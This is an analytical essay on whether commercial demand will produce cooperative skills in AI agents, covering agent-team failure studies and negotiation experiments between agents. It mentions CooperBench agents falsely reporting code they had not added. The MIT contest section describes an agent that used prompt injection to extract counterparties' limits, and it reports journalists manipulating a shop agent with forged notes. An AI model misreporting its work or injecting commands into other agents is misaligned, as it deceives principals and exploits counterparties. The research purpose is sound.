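So far the critics have predicted that companies will spend too little, but companies can also spend too much on a skill, such as talking the hotel down by another $20. Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that people may pay a great deal for knowledge that is worth nothing to society.

In his example, each member of a community owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. Members can trade these claims in advance. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. One member secretly learns that the year will be good. Her 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but the others don't know this, so she sells them for 40 units of today's corn and uses that to buy 133 more good-year claims. She ends up with 333 units instead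 of 200, and the other members lose what she gains.

If everyone had heard the news at the same time, nobody would have bought bad-year claims, and each member would still have ended up with 200 units. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for this news, although each member would pay a lot to be the only one to have it.

This result assumes that people can only trade on the news. If they can also change what they produce, public knowledge becomes useful because they can prepare for the kind of year that is coming. A person with secret knowledge may also want to publish it after placing her bets, so that prices move in her favour. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that when people can change production, they may or may not spend too much on gathering information.

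Negotiating agents can use what they learn about the other side to gain at its expense or to benefit both. If the hotel's agent works out that the traveller has already bought a flight and has nowhere else to stay, it can ask for a price closer to $300. It can also offer a deal that is better for both sides if it works out that the traveller values free cancellation. The hotel will pay for either result, and the same ability to understand the other side may produce both.

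Hirshleifer also noted that disagreement can lead people to fund research that isn't worth its cost. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and finding out which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. No owner would pay $100 alone, but if several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will share the cost and hold the race. Companies that are each convinced they have the best negotiating agent could overspend in the same way.

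### When both sides hire experts

*Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) describes how spending of this kind can destroy deals as well as waste money. In its model, financial firms hire experts who can estimate what a security is worth when another firm makes an offer. A seller who knows that the buyer has good experts offers better terms, because the buyer may recognise a bad price and refuse. The buyer therefore benefits from having experts even if it never uses what they know. Other firms hire experts for the same protection, and nobody ends up with an advantage.

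The problem gets worse when the value of securities suddenly becomes more uncertain. The experts know less than before, but their advantage over the other side matters more. A seller fears that a well-informed buyer will accept only when the price is too low, and a buyer has the opposite fear. If the price concession needed to overcome these fears costs more than the deal is worth, firms stop making trades that could benefit them. Glode and colleagues show that firms will hire this many experts even when they know such a shock is possible, because experts help them in normal times.

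They compare this to a divorce. If only one spouse hires an expensive lawyer, that spouse gains a large advantage. If both do, the lawyers may cancel each other out, and cheaper ones would have divided the property just as well. The gains in the financial model also cancel out, as Dafoe and colleagues expect of coercive skills. The firms have still paid for their skills, and in bad times they also lose the trades.

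Glode and colleagues assumed that expertise has no social value to isolate this one incentive, and they do not claim that financial professionals do nothing useful. Their model also concerns one-to-one trades between firms in things whose value is hard to judge, so it should apply better to agents negotiating over used cars or advertising contracts than to agents negotiating over a hotel room, where each side mostly knows its own limit.

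Some skills harm people who take no part in the agents' dealings. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices using rivals' prices, past sales data and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing sellers, at drivers' expense. The software was simple compared with current AI agents, and the researchers expect the potential profits to lead firms to use more advanced systems for the same purpose.

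### Patents, platforms and corporate generosity

Patents are a long-standing answer to copying. Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, gives the usual justification that a patent lets inventors keep returns others would otherwise take, and so brings private spending on invention closer to its value to society. Arrow thought patents could do only part of this. Suppose tests show that a metal resists high heat, and this prompts someone else to test related metals. The second inventor has used the first one's discovery and should in principle pay for it, but no workable law could charge for every such use.

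Patents also restrict the use of whatever they protect. Hirshleifer pointed out that cotton production would have grown much less if Eli Whitney had obtained the fees he wanted for his cotton gin. Nelson corrected his earlier view after people patented some results of basic research, and he devoted most of his 2006 essay to the problems this caused. A patent would be a particular problem for a dispute procedure that needs many adopters, because fees would put some of them off.

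Hirshleifer thought inventors might have another source of income. Whitney knew before anyone else that cotton-growing land was likely to rise in value, so he could have profited by buying some. Similarly, a company with an excellent negotiating method could keep it secret and use it in its own trades. This weakens the prediction that companies will invest too little, but Hirshleifer could not say whether such profits would be too small or too large, because they have no fixed relation to what an invention is worth.

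A better reply is that platforms earn money when agents make deals. A booking site that takes a 10 per cent commission earns $24 if the traveller and the hotel agree on $240, and nothing if they fail to agree. Raising the price by $10 would earn it only $1 more. The site therefore has a strong reason to help agents reach agreement and little reason to care which side concedes more. It can also set one standard for everyone who trades there, and it handles enough deals to notice failures that a single customer would never encounter.

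This reasoning applies only to deals made on the platform. The site earns nothing from better deals elsewhere or from preventing noise that keeps a rented flat's neighbours awake. Because it takes a commission on the price, it also earns more if all the hotels raise their rates together and travellers keep booking. Arrow's analysis suggests that a platform with a monopoly would also have less reason to innovate than an inventor in a competitive market, because an invention would replace profits it already has and it would gain only the difference.

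Companies also pay for some research that others can use freely. Google DeepMind helps to fund the 2026 call, and its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states that "no single lab" can solve the safety of interacting agents. A company may fund this work because its staff care about the results, as Askell and colleagues observe of AI companies generally. It may also expect its own products to benefit when everyone's agents behave better. Sharing the cost with other funders makes the research cheaper for each company, which is one way around the problem of ten companies waiting for one another.

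Corporate funding of this kind shows that companies can pay for research their customers haven't asked for. But Google DeepMind and its partners chose these topics because they thought ordinary business was unlikely to cover them, so the funding is weaker evidence that commercial demand would produce the same work.

### What the two positions predict

Taken together, the arguments about undersupply and misdirected spending lead to different predictions for different skills:

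| Skill | Predicted supply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a single-principal team | Plentiful | The owner bears the cost of failures, and general progress in AI helps |
| Understanding what the user wants | Plentiful | Users can notice poor service and switch |
| Exchanging offers and payments | Plentiful, but security may lag | Companies need common formats, which can become entrenched before anyone has made them secure |
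| Finding terms that enlarge the surplus | Moderate | Both sides gain, but rivals can copy general methods |
| Winning a larger share of the surplus | Excessive | The skill is worth more to its buyer than to society |
| Making believable promises to strangers' agents | Good inside large platforms, poor between them | A method pays only once others adopt it |
| Avoiding stand-offs and carried-out threats | Good for frequent failures, poor for rare ones | Buyers seldom see the costliest failures before they choose an agent |
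| Regard for third parties | Poor | People outside the deal get the benefit and don't pay for it |
| Keeping prices high together with other sellers | Excessive | Sellers gain at their customers' expense |

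## What companies are buying now, and whether teamwork skill carries over to rivals

Developers learn most from the interactions their agents already have, so the products on sale today give some indication of which skills companies will build. By late 2026, customers could use AI assistants that help them shop at fixed prices, software that negotiates with suppliers, and products in which several agents work on one task for the same person or company. Much of the evidence on how widely customers use these products comes from firms that sell them.

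### Shopping through an assistant

According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), Americans spent 9.5 per cent more online on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, and traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose by 91 per cent. Adobe, which sells software that tracks such visits, counts a visit as AI traffic when a shopper clicks a link in an AI service and lands on a retailer's site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Shoppers counted this way may still have done all the buying themselves.

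Adobe did not publish the share of visits or sales that came this way. If total traffic stayed the same, a 91 per cent rise could take that share from 1 per cent of visits to about 2, or from 10 per cent to about 19. Growth has also slowed from 670 per cent on Cyber Monday 2025.

Analysts disagree about whether visitors who arrive through AI are more likely to buy than others. Adobe found that they were 72 per cent more likely to complete a purchase. *KI-Shopping* (2026), by the German trade site etailment, contrasts this with figures from Quantum Metric, another analytics company. In the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01 per cent of visits through AI ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82 per cent of all visits. Both companies could be right, because they measured different days and used different comparisons. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, counted 6.6 times as many orders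 through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025. But etailment also reports that automated shopping agents have so far placed far fewer orders than people.

Forecasts suggest a much bigger market than these measurements do. Before the sales began, the software company Salesforce expected AI tools, including agents, to influence $75.8 billion of the week's $357 billion in online sales worldwide, or about 21 per cent, according to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026). However, an assistant can influence a sale without making it. Futurologists working for Mastercard predict that by 2030 one in ten consumers will let an AI assistant shop and pay for them, according to Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*.

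Companies are therefore paying mainly for assistants that understand the user and compare offers, and fixed prices give these assistants no practice at bargaining.

### Negotiating with suppliers

Companies often negotiate prices when they buy from each other, so conflicting interests appear much sooner here. The payments news site PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators "at scale" and that the resulting contracts are binding. This is good evidence that some large buyers will pay for negotiating software. But "at scale" doesn't specify how many contracts the software handles, what they are worth or whether the suppliers use agents too. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's sales staff, the deal doesn't involve agents dealing with one another.

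Other companies seem less interested. Magnus Lindkvist, a futurologist who spoke at the Mastercard event, thinks business-to-business trade has the most to gain from agents because its prices are already negotiable. But he told Business Leader that he currently sees only "a mild interest", since most firms use AI as a quick research tool. Both accounts may be accurate, because a very large buyer has more small contracts than its staff can negotiate, while a mid-sized firm may have few enough to handle by phone.

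Some of the best-known examples of agents bargaining with agents are experiments, including one at Anthropic in which agents traded employees' belongings and an MIT-led contest with more than 180,000 negotiations. These experiments show that developers and researchers are interested in the skill, but not that companies are buying it.

### Teams that work for one principal

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners think most current uses of multiple agents are teams run by one principal. Research on multi-agent systems fits this description. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven popular systems that run groups of agents on tasks such as coding and mathematics. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents take roles in an imaginary software company, and a chief executive and a product officer discuss what to build for the user.

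Researchers choose which systems to study, so this sample does not give market shares. Revenue from coding products would not give them either, because a customer may be able to use the same subscription to run one agent or several. Still, the funders are probably right, because most AI shopping ends with a person buying at a fixed price and supplier negotiation is concentrated among large firms.

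Most of the money spent on agent teams may not go toward training agents to share a goal. A developer can build a team from copies of an existing model by telling each one its role, the order of work and whom to report to. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CooperBench* that existing systems largely rely on such scaffolding, on strict workflows or on active supervision. Customers may therefore be paying for better management of agents that have learned little about working together.

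Companies can also avoid the problem by giving the whole job to one agent, but the traveller and the hotel cannot, because neither would let the other's agent set the price.

### How well agents work in teams

Cemri and colleagues found that the seven systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. To find out why, six experts read 150 records of agents at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines, and sorted the problems into 14 types. The researchers then checked that a language model mostly agreed with the experts and used it to label 1,642 records.

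Faults in a system's design accounted for about 44 per cent of the failures. For example, agents repeated steps or didn't notice that they had finished. About 32 per cent arose between agents. In one case, an agent that ran a phone app knew which username format the app required but didn't tell the supervising agent, which never asked and kept failing to log in. The remaining 24 per cent were failures to check the work properly. For example, ChatDev once produced a chess program that compiled but failed when someone tried to play a game by the rules.

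The researchers fixed part of this without changing the model. ChatDev's product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed, and giving the chief executive the final say improved the success rate by 9.4 per cent. Adding a check that the finished product met the user's overall goal improved it by 15.6 per cent. Many tasks still failed, and Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve the rest. They also think that common message formats won't be enough, because agents misunderstood one another even when they used plain language within the same system. They suggest training agents to work out what other agents need to know.

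These failure rates reflect both how hard the tasks were and how badly the agents worked together. CooperBench separates the two by comparing a pair of agents with one agent doing the same work. Khatua and colleagues at Stanford University and SAP Labs built 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code.

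Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time. When both have finished, the researchers merge the two versions and test both features, and the pair succeeds only if both work. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of one agent working alone. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature that could fail, some of that decline would occur even with perfect coordination. For example, if each agent had an independent 83 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed about 69 per cent of the time in a group of two, 57 per cent in a group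 of three and 47 per cent in a group of four. The measured rates for three and four agents are clearly lower, which suggests that agents in larger groups also interfere with one another more, although the sample is small.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This helped them avoid editing the same lines, but it did not significantly raise their success rate. In one task, two agents divided up the code correctly and still failed, because they never discussed which values their parts of the program should use. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely, they found three main causes:

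| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears the other's plan and then works as if the other's code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent reports that it has added a piece of code, but the code is missing |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer |

These agents gained nothing by breaking commitments, yet a third of their failures came from doing so. Some unreliability is therefore incompetence, and companies that want working software have a strong reason to fix it.

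Khatua and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by leaving out the supervisors and shared workspaces that a business could provide, because they wanted to measure the models' own ability to cooperate. Their results are therefore better evidence about that ability than about commercial products. The models also date from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so success rates are probably higher today. The gap between one agent and two may not have closed, though, because newer models may have improved at working both alone and in pairs.

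Researchers were still working on these problems in the autumn of 2026. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a new classification of the ways messages between agents go wrong. It covers only attempts that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often current teams fail. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing why agent teams fail, describes coordination between agents as brittle, but it bases this partly on Cemri and colleagues and a 2024 benchmark. Both papers are stronger evidence of continued research interest than of poor performance by current agents.

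Khatua and colleagues found that some pairs of agents did well by dividing the roles, specifying exactly which lines each would edit, or offering each other complete alternative plans. They expect that training agents together and rewarding joint success would make this behaviour more reliable. Companies have a reason to pay for such training when a job is too large or too urgent for one agent. They can use a single agent for smaller jobs, and will be able to do more jobs this way as single agents become capable of longer tasks.

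SAP, a software company, helped fund CooperBench, as did the US National Science Foundation, the US Office of Naval Research and a defence laboratory. Teamwork is the cooperative skill that businesses have the clearest reason to buy, but public money still helped pay for measuring it.

### The argument that training alone will not produce cooperation

Even perfect teamwork might not help agents that act for rivals. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues make a broader version of this objection in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). Trivedi is an independent researcher, and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind and the University of Washington. They call the usual way of developing AI "solipsistic", after solipsism, the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists.

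In their account, developers usually assume that the world does not react to an AI system's actions, that it will be the same after release as it was in training, and that other agents are objects to predict rather than players with their own strategies. These assumptions are reasonable for much coding work, since software tests don't change when an agent learns to pass them. But a hotel's agent may change its offers once it has learned how a traveller's agent behaves.

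Trivedi and colleagues express the difference mathematically by comparing a system's performance against historical data, *J*<sub>train</sub>, with its performance once others have reacted to it, *J*<sub>deploy</sub>. They call a system self-undermining if a change that improves *J*<sub>train</sub> makes *J*<sub>deploy</sub> worse. A change affects *J*<sub>deploy</sub> through the direct gain it would bring if nobody else changed their behaviour, and through the gain or loss from others' reactions. The system is self-undermining when the loss from those reactions exceeds the direct gain.

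Suppose a hotel sells 100 rooms a night at $240 and would accept as little as $180, so it gains $60 a room, or $6,000. Its agent learns from past records that travellers' agents always accept $1 more, and so predicts a gain of $6,100. But once the hotel charges $241, the travellers' agents learn to look elsewhere, and two of them leave. The hotel now gains $61 on each of 98 rooms, or $5,978, which is less than before it used what its agent learned. If only one had left, the hotel would have gained $6,039 and come out ahead.

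The proof therefore shows when the problem occurs, but not how often. Trivedi and colleagues expect it to worsen as systems become more capable, because exploiting others more effectively gives them a stronger reason to change. That is plausible, but a company losing money this way can also see that something is wrong and retrain its agent.

Their argument is stronger when no company can solve the problem alone. One of their examples resembles Hammond and colleagues' assistant that reserves tables all over town, except that several systems compete and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and no company could help its own users by being the only one to stop making extra reservations.

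Game theorists call such a pattern an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A society may have several equilibria, some much better than others. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches the good ones and avoids the bad ones. Part of their conclusion is therefore true by definition, since no amount of training can give one agent a property that belongs to a whole society. But one agent can have more or less cooperative competence in Dafoe and colleagues' sense, and only experiments can show whether ordinary training improves it.

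Trivedi and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how others will react. Each side would have to predict the other's predictions, and so on without end, so any real system must stop at some point. They cite experiments in which language models did well in single exchanges but, in repeated games, betrayed their partners, refused to forgive them and failed to coordinate. These experiments used older models. People have the same limit and still manage to bargain, so an agent may need only a rough idea of what the other side will do.

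Trivedi and colleagues also mention evidence on the other side, an experiment in which competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate. They reply that the agents met the same partners repeatedly under fixed rules, which are the classic conditions for cooperation, and that agents on open markets often lack them. This is a good reason to doubt that markets will produce cooperation everywhere, but it also suggests that agents may already have much of the ability and use it when the conditions are right.

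They acknowledge that other researchers train agents among other agents that adapt, but they consider this work peripheral to how leading models are produced. They argue that companies mostly add coordination after training, by arranging how finished models exchange messages. If so, commercial demand for agent teams has so far done little to change what the models learn. Their position paper consists of a formal argument and examples from other people's research. It does not compare a model trained alone with one trained among others, so it cannot show how much the difference matters.

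### Which abilities could carry over

Training a team together would remove the assumption that others don't react, because teammates adapt to one another. But they adapt in order to help. Some of what they learn should be useful with a counterparty, and some could be harmful:

| Ability | In a team with one principal | With a counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the other agent | Remember what it has said it will do | Also consider whether it has a reason to lie |
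| Sharing information | Tell the others anything useful | Reveal a wish for free cancellation, but perhaps not the $300 limit |
| Making promises | Describe exactly what one will do, then do it | The same, with proof or a penalty if either side could gain by breaking its word |
| Settling disagreements | Let a supervising agent decide | Find terms that both principals accept |

The behaviours most likely to carry over to rivals are those that Khatua and colleagues saw in successful pairs. An agent that offered two complete plans turned a complicated problem into a simple choice for its partner. A hotel's agent could do the same by offering the room at $240 without free cancellation or $255 with it. The traveller's choice would show whether free cancellation is worth the extra $15 to them, without requiring them to reveal the most they would pay. Agents that made precise promises were also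 easier to rely on, because their partners could check the result.

Trust is the clearest case of a teamwork habit that might not carry over to dealings with rivals. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to doubt claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them. This may be one reason agents ignored what their partners told them about work they couldn't see. A developer could improve teamwork by training agents to believe such claims, but a rival could then exploit that trust.

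Misplaced trust can cost an AI agent money. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Journalists twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, once by showing it forged notes of a board meeting. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. The journalists were people rather than rival agents, and the model is no longer new, but an agent that trusts everyone has the same weakness when it deals with rival agents.

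In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated on a large scale without anyone asking them to. Coordination can therefore arise unplanned, but this case doesn't show that it will benefit people outside the group.

Teamwork skill will probably carry over only partly to dealings with rivals. Training for teamwork should make agents better at following a conversation, keeping track of promises and proposing clear options. It gives them much less practice at deciding what to reveal, whom to believe and when to walk away. A developer might tell its agents whether they are dealing with a teammate or a rival, but they would still need to have learned how to behave with each.

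### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test this by giving three copies of one model the same amount of further training. One copy would practise tasks alone, another in teams that share a reward, and the third by negotiating with agents whose interests partly conflict with its own. All three would then negotiate a kind of deal none had seen in training, with unfamiliar counterparties and private limits like those of the traveller and the hotel.

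Suppose the copy trained alone achieves 60 per cent of the available surplus and the copy trained in negotiation achieves 85 per cent. If the team-trained copy achieves 80 per cent, it has gained most of the benefit without any training on conflicts of interest, which would be strong evidence that demand for teams will produce much of the skill. If it achieves 62 per cent, the skills barely transfer. A result below 60 per cent would suggest that team training taught the copy habits that hurt it in negotiations.

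The researchers would have to measure each side's gain as well as the combined gain. An agent that reveals everything and accepts any terms might complete every deal and leave its principal with almost nothing. Customers wouldn't keep such an agent, so a high combined gain from its deals would be weak evidence about what companies will sell.

The counterparties should also have time to learn, because Trivedi and colleagues' main claim is about what happens after others adapt. If the team-trained copy did well in the first round and steadily worse afterwards, that would support their claim. Trivedi and colleagues say no existing test meets all their requirements for such an evaluation. The counterparties must adapt strategically, the researchers must decide how far each side models the other and which stable outcome they are measuring, and scores must be comparable between runs.

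Comparing existing models' scores on teamwork and negotiation tests would be cheaper but could mislead, because a generally more capable model may do better on both even if practice at one doesn't improve the other. Starting from copies of one model avoids this problem. The researchers should also record the costs to people outside each deal, since two agents can agree more easily if they pass some of their costs to others.

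## Bargaining: whether products reward better deals or larger shares

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $1,000 for a used camera and the seller will accept as little as $910. The surplus is $90. Two ordinary agents settle on $955, so each side gains $45. A company then offers a better agent for $10 a deal. Against an ordinary agent, it moves the price by $20 in its owner's favour, but two better agents settle on $955 again.

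If only the buyer has the better agent, the price falls to $935. The buyer gains $65, or $55 after paying for the agent, and the seller gains $25. If the seller also spends $10 on the agent, the price returns to $955 and each side ends up with $35. Each side therefore does best to buy the agent whatever the other does, and together they spend $20 to trade at the same price as before. They could save that money by letting a program split the surplus by a fixed rule, but only if each trusted the other to accept the result.

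The better agent may also make agreement more likely. Suppose ordinary agents agree only 60 per cent of the time because they hold out too long, and two better agents agree 90 per cent of the time. The average surplus rises from $54 to $81. That is a gain of $27 for $20 spent, so the purchase now benefits the two sides together. If the rate is 75 per cent when only one side has the better agent, the average gains after paying for the agents are:

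| Who has the better agent | Agents always agree | Agents agree 60, 75 or 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $45 each | $27 each |
| One side only | $55 for that side, $25 for the other | $38.75 for that side, $18.75 for the other |
| Both sides | $35 each | $30.50 each |

Buying the better agent is each side's best choice in both columns, so sales would be the same whether the agent helped the pair or hurt them. The two agents cost $20, and each percentage point added to the agreement rate is worth 90 cents to the pair, so the agents help only if they raise that rate by more than 22 points. A better price for one side could come from either column, so the useful evidence is how often agents agree and how much both sides gain.

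### A market run by employees' agents

Anthropic's Project Deal, published in April 2026, measured the effect of having a better agent in trades of real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting their owners.

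Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they learned which one after answering a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

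Participants did better with Opus than with Haiku on most of the measures that Anthropic could count:

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, which could be chance |
| Price for the same item, as a seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price for the same item, as a buyer | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large for a market where the average price was about $20. In one case an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, after asking for $60 and letting several agents bid the price up. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

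If both sides move from Haiku to Opus, the seller's $2.68 increase and the buyer's $2.45 reduction nearly cancel, and the price rises by only about 23 cents. As in the camera example, each side pays for an advantage that disappears once the other has it too.

The participants didn't notice their losses. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 while Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. These averages are weak evidence, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions cancel out. But people with Opus were also only about 0.2 points out of 7 more satisfied, which could be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus agent's results and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's.

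These people had an easier task than ordinary customers because they could compare the results of all four markets. They may have been right not to mind a difference of a few dollars if they cared more about which books or bicycles they got. Either way, a company would have struggled to sell them the stronger model based on their own experience.

Asking agents to bargain harder didn't help. According to the blogger dgallitelli, who worked from the study's technical appendix, about 41 per cent of participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell.

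The agents could follow instructions about style. One bargained throughout as a weary cowboy because its owner had asked it to. A more likely explanation is that "negotiate hard" gives a model little it can use. The market was also a friendly one among colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive.

### Extra deals, created or taken

The two extra deals per Opus user may be new deals or ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. An Opus agent might find a match that a Haiku agent would have missed, or it might only reach a cheap bicycle before a Haiku agent does. The total number of deals in each of the four markets gives a rough test, because if Opus agents only took deals from Haiku agents, a market where everyone has Opus should not have more deals than a mixed one.

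dgallitelli gives 782 deals across all four markets and also sorts some of them by the models involved: 115 between two Opus agents, 93 in which Opus sold to Haiku, 104 in which Haiku sold to Opus, and 52 between two Haiku agents. These add up to 364. They must come from the two mixed markets alone, since the real market by itself had 186 deals between Opus agents. That leaves 418 deals for the two all-Opus markets, 186 in the real one and 232 in the other.

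The all-Opus markets averaged 209 deals and the mixed ones 182. If about half the participants in the mixed markets had each model, Opus users averaged about 6.2 deals each and Haiku users about 4.4. If Opus users took all their extra deals from others, a market in which all 69 people have Opus should still produce about 182 deals. If the extra deals were all new, everyone should reach about 6.2 deals, for a total of about 214, because each deal involves two people.

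The average of 209 is much closer to the second prediction. But the two all-Opus markets had identical rules and still differed by 46 deals, more than the 32 between the predictions. The real market's total was near the first prediction, and the other market's total exceeded the second. The totals lean towards creation, but Anthropic would need many more runs to settle the question.

More deals also don't guarantee more surplus. One agent understood its owner's taste well enough to buy him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The purchase counts as a completed deal, but he probably gained little from it.

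### The book exchange

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated trades on an open trading floor so that everyone could take home a book they would enjoy. The French technology site Clubic reported 201 participants. Anthropic afterwards re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the comparisons depend much less on luck than those in Project Deal.

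Anthropic also checked how well the agents knew their owners by comparing each participant's ranking of ten books with the agent's ranking of the same books. The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would have matched 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. It also concludes that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they served.

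According to Clubic, half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, likewise reports that a better model raised the score six times as much as a ruthless instruction.

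The score is based on the ranking that Claude drew up for each person, so it measures how well the agent satisfied its owner's estimated preferences. The agent misjudges 39 per cent of pairs, so some of the 0.12 will not benefit the owner. A longer interview might help the owner more than a stronger negotiator would.

The 0.02 is more informative about restraint, because it is roughly the small amount a customer gave up by sending an agent that also looked after other people. If the other participants together gained more than 0.02 from each cooperative agent, the instruction benefited the market as a whole. A customer who looks only at their own result still has a reason to choose the ruthless agent, though probably one too small to notice.

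Both experiments set Claude against Claude, so they can't show how a considerate agent would fare against one that a rival company had built to exploit it.

### What warmth, dominance and hidden commands earned

A competition run from MIT partly addressed this, because its entrants were trying to beat one another. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between them came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Clubic reports that Vaccaro has now analysed more than 180,000.

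The chair negotiation covered only price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer covered several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions, each giving way on what mattered less to it.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance on a scale from 0 to 100, and a researcher checked some of the ratings. Warm agents, which are friendly and show understanding of the other side's needs, reached deals significantly more often in all kinds of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more value. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned less than cold agents, so their advantage came from avoiding breakdowns.

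In the camera example, a warm agent that reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time and gets $40 of the $90 gains an average of $32 per negotiation. A cold agent that gets $50 but reaches a deal only 55 per cent of the time gains an average of $27.50. An owner who looked only at completed deals would wrongly prefer the cold agent.

Dominant agents were instructed to be assertive and concentrate on their own side's interests. In the deals they reached, they earned more by taking a larger share, but they created less value with the other side. They didn't reach deals more often.

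These results are correlations. The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The result on breakdowns is still plausible, since an agent gives up little by being warm and gains nothing from a lost deal.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection: it slipped commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent then proposed terms worse for the first agent than those it had revealed it might accept, the first agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Against the camera buyer, such an agent would learn that the limit was $1,000 and could hold out for $990, which would leave the buyer with a gain of $10 and create no value.

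This agent ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how satisfied the other agents were with the negotiation. It lost the competition because the organisers counted the other side's satisfaction and the total value created as well as each agent's own winnings. A customer choosing an agent has no such scoring rule. The agent's creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, and Vaccaro and colleagues think the agent's techniques may already be influencing commercial products. One entrant's job is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows that some people who build these products know how to use such techniques.

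The overall winner was instructed to prepare by working out its own priorities, the value of each issue, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted, and to hide this reasoning from the counterparty. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. This is the best evidence so far that one skill can both create and claim value, and it supports the optimists' view that companies will produce value-creating agents while trying to build profitable ones.

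Instructions had a large effect here but almost none in Project Deal. The entrants had days to refine detailed methods and test them against other agents, while Anthropic's employees in Project Deal mentioned a preference in a short interview. Most customers will behave like the employees, so the developer will usually decide how an agent bargains.

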